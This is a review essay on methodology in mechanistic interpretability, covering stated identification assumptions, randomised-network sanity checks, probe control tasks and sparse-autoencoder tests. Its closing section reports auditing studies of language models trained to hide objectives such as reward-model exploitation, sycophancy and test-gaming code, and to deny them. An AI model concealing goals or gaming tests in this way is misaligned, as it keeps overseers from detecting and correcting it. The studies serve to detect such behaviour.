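On this view, a chain of supporting claims may end at an openly stated assumption. Researchers can publish without proving the assumption, as long as they make their claim conditional on it. For example, they might claim that *if* ablation removes the rest of the network's influence without disturbing the circuit, *then* the heads in the circuit produce most of the behavior being studied. An experiment can support this conditional claim even when nobody has tested the assumption. Anyone who wants to assert the conclusion unconditionally still has to test it, so the regress remains, but readers can see where the testing stopped.

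The argument for this view is that every causal claim has premises, whether or not they are stated, and that stated premises are much easier to criticise. Lin and Liu, who defend the view, say that interpretability researchers repeatedly adopt causal words such as "circuit", leave their assumptions unstated, and learn a year or more later that one of them was doubtful. In 2024, for example, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the subspace patching illusion, which called into question the assumption that the patched direction is the one the behaviour depends on. If earlier papers had stated this assumption, someone might have tested it sooner. Even if nobody had, readers would have known in 2024 which published results to doubt.

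### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu's slogan is "Validation is not identification." A validation metric, such as faithfulness, records what happened when the researcher intervened. A claim is identified when the evidence and the stated assumptions together rule out every rival explanation. An experiment by Makelov and colleagues shows how a claim can appear validated without being identified. They patched what looked like the right direction for a known feature, and the model's behaviour changed as expected. They then activated a direction at right angles to it in the same subspace, and the behaviour changed in the same way. The first result looked like good validation, but it couldn't establish which direction the model uses.

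For autoencoders, the point follows from simple algebra, which Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) set out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Let $r$ be the encoder, $q$ the decoder and $a$ any invertible transformation. Then

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - q(r(\mathbf{x})) \rVert_2^2 = \lVert \mathbf{x} - (q \circ a)\big((a^{-1} \circ r)(\mathbf{x})\big) \rVert_2^2$$

The second autoencoder mixes the encoded numbers and reverses the mixing before decoding, so its reconstruction error is identical. If one number represents speech and another represents music in the first autoencoder, each may represent a blend of speech and music in the second. An SAE's sparsity penalty excludes many of these mixed versions because they usually need more nonzero numbers. However, Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse solutions can still score about equally well.

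Lin and Liu list the identification assumptions behind four methods. One of the methods, causal abstraction, compares a network with a simple algorithm that the researcher proposes. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm to a part of activation space, then swaps the variable's value between two inputs in both the algorithm and the network. The researcher then counts how often the algorithm and the network give the same output after the swap.

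| Method | Usual validation metric | What must also be true | How a good claim can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in logit difference | The chosen components cover every causal pathway, the patch wakes no dormant pathway, and the metric captures the behaviour | The effect travels through a parallel or dormant pathway |
| SAEs | Change in behaviour when the researcher steers with a feature | The directions are the network's own, don't break down further, stand for one concept each, and leave nothing relevant out | A direction affects behaviour without being one of the network's own units |
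| Causal abstraction | Rate of agreement between algorithm and network | The match survives intervention, and the search found a real match | The search procedure learned a spurious match |
| Probing with ablation | Effect of the ablation | The concept sits in a small part of the network, the ablation removes all of it, and the change in behaviour reflects that concept | The ablation has no effect because the concept is spread across many neurons |

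### How often researchers state their assumptions

Lin and Liu first checked whether ten papers, including Wang and colleagues' study of the indirect-object circuit, stated such assumptions. They chose the papers to cover the main methods, so the results don't show how common a practice is in the field. One person coded each paper, searching the main text as well as the abstract.

None of the ten papers had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. The coder found no test in any paper that could have refuted that paper's main claim, but did find a partial sensitivity analysis in three. Five papers used a validation metric to support a causal claim without stating what else the claim required, which Lin and Liu call validation metric substitution. Three more did so with caveats. The other two kept validation separate from identification, and both were studies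 of how validation can fail.

Lin and Liu's coding was too harsh on at least one paper. They credit Wang and colleagues with no test that could have refuted their claim, but Wang and colleagues reported a completeness test that their circuit failed. Lin and Liu also write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways, but that possibility was the reason for the test.

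In a larger audit, two people independently applied the same rubric to 30 papers. They saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. The table gives their rate of agreement and Cohen's kappa ($\kappa$), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| What the coders judged | Agreement | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim the abstract makes | 80% | 0.56 |
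| Whether the paper states its assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Whether it includes a test that could refute the claim | 77% | 0.52 |
| Whether a validation metric stands in for identification | 77% | 0.43 |

Neither coder recorded a dedicated assumptions section in any of the 30 papers. Lin and Liu treat this as their most robust finding, but it is weak evidence that such sections are missing, because the coders worked from abstracts, which don't show what sections the main text contains. The good evidence comes from the ten papers in the first audit.

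Of the 30 papers, 19 substituted a validation metric if the more lenient verdict is used where coders disagreed, and 26 did if the harsher one is used. By the lenient count, all six SAE papers made the substitution, but only two of the seven activation patching papers did. Lin and Liu suggest that published work on the failures of patching has made researchers who use it more careful.

When another person re-coded the 30 papers for whether they stated their assumptions, the new verdicts matched the earlier ones barely more often than chance would predict ($\kappa$ = 0.08). Lin and Liu also argue that this disagreement helps their case, since it suggests that papers don't state assumptions clearly enough to recognise. It could equally mean that the rubric was unclear. But they say that a causal claim logically requires stated assumptions, however many papers leave them out, so their position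 doesn't depend on these counts.

### The disclosure rule applied to the indirect-object circuit

Lin and Liu propose that conferences add a five-part rule to their submission checklists. An author would have to:

1. say in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or only an association;
2. name the identification strategy behind any causal claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each;
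4. give, for each core assumption, a test of it, an analysis of what changes if it is false, or a description of a finding that would count against it;
5. discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

For the indirect-object circuit, the abstract would contain a causal claim supported by activation patching. The assumptions section would list the three assumptions that Lin and Liu identify for patching. Wang and colleagues' own results would supply most of the rest.

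| Assumption | Evidence from the original study | What the claim becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit contains every pathway for the task | It held up when the team removed heads at random, but a targeted search found a gap of 3.09 in logit difference | These heads contribute to the task, and others may too |
| Intervening wakes no dormant pathway | Backup Name Movers took over when the team ablated the Name Movers | A small effect doesn't show that a head is idle |
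| The logit difference captures the behaviour | The right name's average probability was only 49% | The circuit helps explain the choice between two names |

The first two assumptions fail on this evidence, and the third holds only for a narrower task. Wang and colleagues had reported the evidence themselves, so following the rule would mainly have meant putting it beside the 87% faithfulness score, where readers would see why they should not treat the circuit as the complete mechanism.

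A list of assumptions can include only those that somebody has thought of, so the rule can miss problems. It would not have uncovered the score's sensitivity to ablation details, which Miller and colleagues found, or the artefact that Nainani and colleagues traced to how experimenters isolate the circuit. Neither problem matches any of the three assumptions on Lin and Liu's list, even though they compiled it after both studies had appeared.

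### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Limiting a claim to what the evidence supports requires a way to compare the claim with the evidence. Joshi and colleagues use a three-level hierarchy developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They illustrate it with a model that refuses some requests. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the model's internal representation at one layer, and let $\mathbf{y}$ indicate whether the model refuses.

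The lowest level is association. A probe that predicts refusals from $\mathbf{h}$ shows that $p(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{h}) \neq p(\mathbf{y})$. This supports the claim that refusal can be read from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both $\mathbf{h}$ and the refusals.

The next level is intervention, written $p(\mathbf{y} \mid do(\mathbf{h} := \tilde{\mathbf{h}}))$. The "do" means the researcher sets the representation to $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ instead of waiting for that value to occur. If the refusal rate changes, intervening at this layer affects refusal on the tested prompts. The researcher still can't conclude that the result will hold for new kinds of prompt, or that this is *the* refusal mechanism, since another pathway might have the same effect.

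The highest level is the counterfactual, which concerns a single case. For example, if a user tricked the model into answering a harmful request, we could ask what change to $\mathbf{h}$ would have made it refuse that request. Pearl's procedure for answering such questions has three steps: infer the background conditions from what happened, change the variable of interest, and work out the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that standard patching carries out only the second step, and that counterfactual claims therefore remain largely unverifiable.

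This seems too pessimistic about claims that concern only activations. A network's computation has few hidden background conditions, so a researcher can rerun the same prompt with any random choices fixed, replace one activation and record the new output. A claim about concepts, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the danger", is harder to test because the researcher must first know which activations amount to recognising danger. Joshi and colleagues themselves list the conditions under which patching gives a true counterfactual answer as an open question.

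They also ran a pilot study of how often claims are worded more strongly than their evidence supports. Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight, gave each of 186 claims from 50 papers one level for its method and another for its wording. Phrases such as "correlates with" counted as the lowest level, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as the highest. The wording was at a higher level than the method in 53.5% of the claims. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the mismatch.

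That percentage is rough. The coding ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues excused claims whose only fault was a conventional verb or the word "the", the figure fell to 47%. When the same Claude model coded the claims again from a fixed prompt, it was 41.9%. Seven language models all agreed on the level of the wording for only about a third of the claims. The checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors places "encodes" at the lowest level, although their study counted it at the highest. They warn against taking the result as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. But it does suggest that a reader can't tell from the word "encodes" what the experimenter did, which is a good reason to describe an experiment's result in plainer terms.

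Stating an assumption can also help researchers see where a method will fail. Joshi and colleagues describe a type of autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts differing in a few concepts. Under stated conditions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary in the data. But if sentiment and topic always change together, it can't separate them. A researcher who knows this can check whether any concepts in the data always change together before relying on the result.

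### Axioms for a mechanistic interpretation

Another way to make assumptions explicit is to define in advance what would make an interpretation correct. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) do this with axioms. They divide a network into steps and propose an algorithm with the same number of steps. The algorithm works on symbols, such as words or logical formulas. A function $\alpha$ translates activations into symbols, and $\gamma$ translates symbols back into activations.

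In simplified notation, let $T_i(x)$ be the network's activations after $i$ steps on input $x$, $H_i(x)$ the algorithm's symbols after $i$ steps, $h_i$ the algorithm's step number $i$ alone, and $R_i$ the rest of the network after step $i$. The network's final output is $t(x)$. The four axioms are that each of these equations holds with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ on inputs from a stated distribution:

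$$\alpha_i(T_i(x)) = H_i(x)$$

$$\alpha_i(T_i(x)) = h_i\big(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x))\big)$$

$$t(x) = R_i\big(\gamma_i(H_i(x))\big)$$

$$t(x) = R_i\big(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x))))\big)$$

The first two compare internal states. In the first, the algorithm has run from the start, and in the second it runs one step from the network's own state. The last two put the algorithm's result back into the network and check the final output, first after the whole run so far and then after one step. Both the whole-run and one-step versions are needed because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole run could be wrong on as many as half.

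Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a small transformer they had trained to solve a logic problem called 2-SAT. The transformer took a formula such as "($x_0$ or $x_1$) and ($x_1$ or not $x_2$)" and had to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes it true. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the transformer was right 99.76% of the time.

The researchers concluded that the first layer gathers each clause into a single token position. In the second layer, 34 neurons check the formula against the 32 possible assignments, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any of those neurons is active enough. The researchers described the neurons' behavior in two ways. In the simple version, each neuron has a list of assignments and becomes active if any of them makes the formula true. The other uses decision trees, which allow some assignments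 to make a neuron less active.

| Error rate (upper end of a 95% confidence interval) | Simple version | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm gives the wrong state for the 34 neurons | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| The final answer changes when the algorithm replaces the network up to that point | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple version predicts the network's answers better but describes its neurons less accurately. A researcher who measured only outputs, as faithfulness tests do, would have preferred it. This example illustrates the gap between validation and identification in a network small enough to inspect.

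Researchers who use the axioms still have to choose the translations and decide which states count as equal. The first layer matched its description on every test formula when "$a$ or $b$" counted as the same clause as "$b$ or $a$", but the error rate was about 85% when order mattered. To translate symbols back into activations, the researchers had to set the active neurons to an artificially high value. Without this, the decision-tree version changed the final answer on nearly a quarter of the formulas.

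Palumbo and colleagues met the same issue in an existing interpretation of a network that does modular addition, addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The interpretation matched perfectly when they counted two internal states as equal if both had the same later effects. When they instead rounded one step's values to one decimal place and compared those, the error rate was 100%. They defend the first choice because it ignores differences that have no effect, but they acknowledge that it also weakens the check on the network's internal behaviour. Readers can at least see the choice and reject it. Both networks were trained for a single task, where a researcher can write down every symbol the algorithm needs. Doing this for a general-purpose language model would be far harder.

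### Whether disclosure is premature or too easy

Some researchers think interpretability is too young for formal disclosure of assumptions. Many current methods may be worthless, and it might be better to abandon them quickly than to refine statements of what they assume. Deep learning advanced by trial and error, and theory followed later.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) answer this objection in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They argue that deep learning could do without theory because better predictions gave researchers a clear measure of progress, which research on explaining models lacks. They had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answer yes-or-no questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% proposed a new method and 56% reported a test of faithfulness, but only 11%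 formally defined what they were trying to achieve. The last figure is the least certain. The researchers disagreed with three of the 25 answers they checked by hand, and errors at that rate could wrongly put many papers in such a small group or leave many out.

Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 34 researchers and practitioners also supports this view. When asked about a recent project, 44% said they hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation. But only four of the 34 had used mechanistic interpretability, and Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize tools meant to help users, rather than research into how networks work.

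Lin and Liu have a more direct reply to the charge of prematurity, which is that authors need only write down what their experiments already assume. This is persuasive for activation patching, since Wang and colleagues could have listed all three assumptions in 2022. It is less persuasive for SAEs. An author can state the assumption that "the SAE recovers the network's true features", but researchers disagree about whether a network has a single true set of features, so it isn't clear what evidence would disprove the assumption.

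Disclosure could also become a formality. Lin and Liu acknowledge this risk and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from boilerplate, but they also supply templates for authors to copy into their papers, which makes boilerplate easier to produce. Authors can also avoid the rule altogether by describing their results without causal words. This is an improvement if readers then infer a weaker claim, but not if they still read "this feature is associated with deception" as "this feature makes the model deceive".

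The most serious weakness is that an author can follow the rule without testing anything. An author can satisfy its fourth part by describing what would count against an assumption, without ever looking for it. Lin and Liu say elsewhere that authors should test or stress at least one core assumption, but authors may choose which one and how hard to test it. If Wang and colleagues had reported only the removal of random heads and left out the targeted search, their paper would have satisfied the rule just as well.

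### What disclosure achieved in econometrics

Lin and Liu take their model from econometrics, the branch of economics that estimates causes and effects from data. They say econometricians who claim that a treatment affects an outcome name their identification strategy at the start of the paper. The usual assumptions behind such a strategy include that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, and that among people with the same recorded characteristics, treatment is unrelated to potential outcomes. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to adopt the habit of stating such assumptions, not the statistical methods. They concede that this habit hasn't ended disputes among economists.

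A well-known 1991 study by Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger shows what stating assumptions can do. They wanted to estimate how much an extra year of school raises earnings. A simple comparison would mislead, because people who stay in school longer differ from others in many ways. But American pupils born early in the year tended to start school at an older age, so they could reach the legal leaving age with less schooling. Angrist and Krueger assumed that quarter of birth affects earnings only through schooling, and used it to estimate the effect.

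Because that assumption was explicit, critics knew what to challenge. In 1995, John Bound, David Jaeger and Regina Baker pointed out that quarter of birth has so little effect on schooling that even a slight violation of the assumption could badly distort the estimate. When they replaced the real quarters of birth with random ones, the method still produced plausible-looking results. In 2013, Kasey Buckles and Daniel Hungerman showed that children born in winter are more likely to have teenage or unmarried mothers, which gives quarter of birth another possible link to earnings.

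Disclosure thus gave other economists a specific question to investigate instead of a general suspicion. But it didn't make the assumption true, and more than two decades passed before Buckles and Hungerman published their evidence. Readers also can't judge a method's accuracy from a list of its assumptions. In 1986, Robert LaLonde tested the standard non-experimental methods on a job-training programme whose effect was known from a randomised experiment. Many of them gave estimates far from the experimental result.

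An economist may have to state an assumption and leave it untested, because nobody can send the same child through school twice. An interpretability researcher can rerun GPT-2 small on the same sentence with any attention head altered, as many times as necessary. When an interpretability paper lists an untested assumption, the author could often have tested it.

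## The view that methods should first be tested where the answer is known

LaLonde could expose weak econometric methods because he already knew the answer from a randomised experiment. Interpretability researchers can create such cases themselves. They can replace a network's weights with random numbers, which removes everything it has learned, or build a network that runs an algorithm they chose. On this view, a chain of supporting claims may end at a test on such a network. If a method finds nothing in the network with random weights and finds the chosen algorithm in the other, a researcher has good reason to use it on a network that nobody understands.

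Weber's critics used the same reasoning when they fed artificial pulses into their detectors. A method should be tested both where a signal is known to be present and where it is known to be absent. It has to pass both tests, because a method that always reports a signal would pass the first and one that never does would pass the second.

### Saliency maps of random networks

The test for false alarms became well known through saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input (usually the pixels of an image) that matter most to a network's answer. The simplest kind gives each pixel the gradient $\partial S / \partial x$, how fast the score $S$ for the chosen answer changes as the pixel's value $x$ changes. Researchers had proposed many refinements and often judged them by eye, so a map that outlined the bird in a photograph looked like a good explanation.

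In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working back layer by layer from the output, and recomputed the saliency maps after each step. A map that reflects what the network learned should change. Plain gradient maps did, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, stayed the same however much of the network they randomised. The Guided Backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained network. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape explained the label.

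For some other methods, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The bird was still visible after they randomised several layers, and the maps still resembled the originals when the researchers ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the answer. When they took that sign into account, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once.

Researchers still use this test and sometimes conclude too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and takes the low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result shows that the maps depend on the weights, but a misleading map could also depend on them.

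### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also produce a false alarm because it is a trained classifier and may learn the task instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by randomising the labels and leaving the network unchanged. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

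| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were equally accurate on real tags, but the large MLP can memorise nearly any labelling, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked the layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

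Selectivity depends on the probe's size and training settings, which the researcher has to tune. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed a measure that avoids this tuning. The measure is the length of the shortest message that could convey the labels to somebody who already has the activations, including the length needed to describe the probe or to learn it from examples.

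Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the baseline for probes, and recent studies have adapted them to particular shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

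Sometimes a probe is so much more accurate than its controls that the choice of control hardly matters. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for whether a running count is odd or even were at least 99.97% accurate, while control probes were within 0.2 percentage points of 50%.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

SAEs faced a test like the one for saliency maps in Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The researchers used the Pythia models, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each. (An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the network.)

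| Version | What is random | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Everything the model learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | All other weights | The learned embeddings and the overall scale of each weight matrix |
| Re-randomised throughout | All weights | The overall scale of each weight matrix |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training | Nothing learned |
| Noise control | The embeddings, drawn afresh each time a token occurs | The other learned weights, but no stable link between a token and its embedding |

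Each SAE learned from 100 million tokens of text. It had 64 times as many directions as the activations had dimensions, and used 32 of them at a time. The researchers sampled 100 directions per SAE and had the language model Llama 3.1 70B label each one from the texts that activated it. Llama then used the label to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts were the ones that activated the direction. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a correctly marked text ranks above an incorrectly marked one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

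In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations followed a similar pattern, with the random versions generally closer to the trained model than to the noise control. The result held when the researchers varied the size and sparsity of the SAEs on a smaller model, and when they trained some SAEs on a billion tokens. A high average label score therefore can't show that an SAE has found something the network learned.

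One measure did separate trained from random networks. For each direction, let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$, counted over the texts that activate it most. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

is zero if the direction responds to a single token, and rises as it responds to more. In trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it was usually lower and didn't rise in this way. One direction in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant people at a tennis club, medical simulators or shoes. Only the trained model had directions that responded to many different tokens and still matched their labels well. Entropy isn't a measure of abstractness by itself, however, since the noise control had high entropy throughout.

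These findings don't mean that an SAE invents features when it is trained on a random network. Text already has a sparse structure, because only a few of the possible words or topics occur at any point. Suppose an input is $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a long list that is mostly zeros and the columns of $\mathbf{D}$ are directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$ gives

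$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\,\mathbf{z}$$

which is the same sparse list with new directions. An SAE could recover $\mathbf{z}$ and be right about it. In toy experiments, random layers even seemed to make some inputs sparser, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results. They first called the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The current title blames the metrics instead, which fits the evidence better, and they say explicitly that SAEs may still capture more from trained models.

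Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. In the version closest to an ordinary SAE, each learned direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction. On Gemma-2-2B, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for labels, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts. They conclude that standard scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

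This baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some perpendicular direction learned from the data, and two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions would almost never be that similar. SAEs with completely frozen directions did noticeably worse on some measures. For one common type of SAE, freezing reduced the explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58, compared with 0.79 under the looser restriction. For another, it reduced the editing score from about 0.73 to about 0.6. The strongest result against the metrics comes from a test of how well the single best SAE direction predicts a concept, where one ordinary SAE and its frozen counterpart both scored 0.70. Among over 70,000 random directions, some will match a concept by chance.

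### The dead salmon and what it implies for explanations

In 2009, the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain whose signals were related to the photographs. This kind of analysis tests thousands of small regions separately, and a few will pass by chance unless the researcher corrects for the number of tests.

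Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has the same problem. They gave film reviews to a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an early language model, and a probe on its activations distinguished positive from negative reviews better than chance.

The comparison with the salmon is imperfect. Its "response" was noise, whereas a random BERT still passes on information about which words it received. "Superb" and "awful" have different random embeddings, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. The probe found real information, though nothing that BERT had learned. Méloux and colleagues agree that correcting for multiple tests wouldn't be enough, and propose comparing each result with results from random networks. If a method scores $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the trained network and $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(B)}$ on $B$ random copies,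 then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

estimates how often a random network would do at least as well.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on BERT with 20 random copies. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer, but the test couldn't distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. For parts of speech, it could do so only at the middle layers. With 20 copies, $\hat{p}$ can't go below 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. But running many tests calls for a stricter threshold, as the salmon study showed. The simplest correction for testing all 12 of BERT's layers would lower it to about 0.004, which no layer could meet without at least 239 random copies. The findings for the middle layers may well be right, since they also report how far the scores lie from the random ones, but $\hat{p}$ alone doesn't establish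 them.

Méloux and colleagues call this kind of test "a very low bar", and their larger proposal is to treat an explanation as an estimate. A researcher would specify a range of questions $q$ about the network, a set of permitted explanations $e$, and a measure $D$ of how far an explanation's answer is from the network's. The best explanation is the one with the smallest average error:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

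For the indirect-object circuit, the questions might be how ablating various heads changes the logit difference, and the permitted explanations might be all sets of heads. A researcher sees only some prompts and tries only some ablations, so the resulting circuit is an estimate and ought to have a margin of error, as an opinion poll does. The same group's *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* had already found that the measured importance of connections varies between prompts. Under this proposal, a paper would report how often each head appears in the circuit across repeated samples, instead of one set of 26 heads. Méloux and colleagues describe the framework as tentative, and they tested only probes in this paper, not circuits.

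### Which random network is the right comparison

A method can fail one randomisation test and pass another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images of two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and networks trained to recognise only one of them. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed visibly from those it produced for a random network. When an image contains a single object, there is little else to highlight, so the original test may have made Guided Backpropagation look less sensitive to the network than it is.

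Control tasks can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier. The method predicted random tags with 74.48% accuracy, only 19.8 percentage points below its accuracy on real tags, which made it the least selective method in the comparison. Other evidence in the same study suggested otherwise. Control tasks rest on the assumption that the activations contain nothing that helps with random labels, so any success must come from the probe. But activations identify words, and a large language model may be able to learn a random label for each one. A low selectivity score may therefore reflect the language model's abilities as well as the probe's.

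Defenders of the view can reply that the right comparison depends on the claim. A claim that a direction reflects learning should be tested against an untrained network, while a claim that the middle layers add something to the embeddings should be tested against a network that keeps the embeddings and randomises the rest. Méloux and colleagues made the second comparison when they probed Pythia-160m for the latitude and longitude of places. The learned embeddings alone carried some of this information. But probes did much better on the trained model's final layers than on those of copies with the same embeddings and random layers, so the later layers seem to have learned something about geography themselves.

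This is a good reply, but it makes the test depend more on judgment. The researcher has to argue that the random network lacks the property in question and is otherwise similar enough, and this argument rests on assumptions about networks. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) give an example of a guideline for auditing studies, which is to run a method on null baselines and check that its results get worse. They expect the field to develop more detailed rules. Such rules would help most with choosing a baseline.

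### Compiled programs and planted features

A method that passes tests on random networks also needs to find structure that does exist. Researchers can test this for circuits with Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2023. It turns a short program, such as one that sorts a list or counts tokens, into the weights of a transformer that runs it. Because the program determines which heads and MLPs do what, a researcher can check a proposed circuit against the true one. The two circuits that passed all of Shi and colleagues' tests came from compiled programs, which is some evidence that those tests don't reject everything.

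Compiled networks are unusually tidy, with separate directions in activation space for each variable and many weights equal to zero. InterpBench, a benchmark that Rohan Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, instead uses trained networks that still follow a known algorithm. During training, the researchers make matching swaps in the algorithm and the network, as in a test of causal abstraction, and adjust the weights until the outputs agree. They also train the parts outside the intended circuit to have no effect on the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network. The benchmark includes a version of the indirect-object task.

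Testing SAEs this way requires planting known features rather than known algorithms. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made artificial activations by adding together about 20 at a time. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, giving each SAE the correct number of directions and the correct sparsity, and counted how many of the true directions each recovered.

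| How often features occur | Type of SAE | Variance explained | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often | TopK | Not the limiting factor | 99.9% |
| All equally often | BatchTopK | About 67% | 3 of 3,200 |
| Some far more often than others | TopK | About 71% | 43% |
| Some far more often than others | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | About 71% | 7–9% |

An SAE can thus explain most of the variance while missing nearly all the features. In the more realistic setting, it recovers mainly the most common features, which suggests that SAEs could miss rare but dangerous features in a language model.

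It is less clear what the low recovery rates imply about SAEs on real models. Korznikov and colleagues say a more realistic test would only be harder, because the features in their test occur independently of one another. But their test may be harder than reality in one respect, since about 20 features are active at a time in 100 dimensions, or one for every five dimensions. Their SAEs on Gemma-2-2B used between 80 and 320 directions at a time in 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 7 to 29. Heap and colleagues planted 512 features in 256 dimensions with about five active at a time, and a plain SAE recovered them almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was chosen well. The two teams used different SAEs and different data, so these experiments alone don't show how much the number of active features per dimension matters.

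### Finding a hidden behaviour

Auditing tests plant behavior closer to what safety researchers fear. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three found the hidden objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The result shows that an audit can work, but not how much interpretability contributed.

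Human teams can't repeat a test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's interests, or writing code that passes tests without solving the problem. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. They then trained all the versions not to admit to their behaviour. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and a judge model decided whether any of them was right.

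| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

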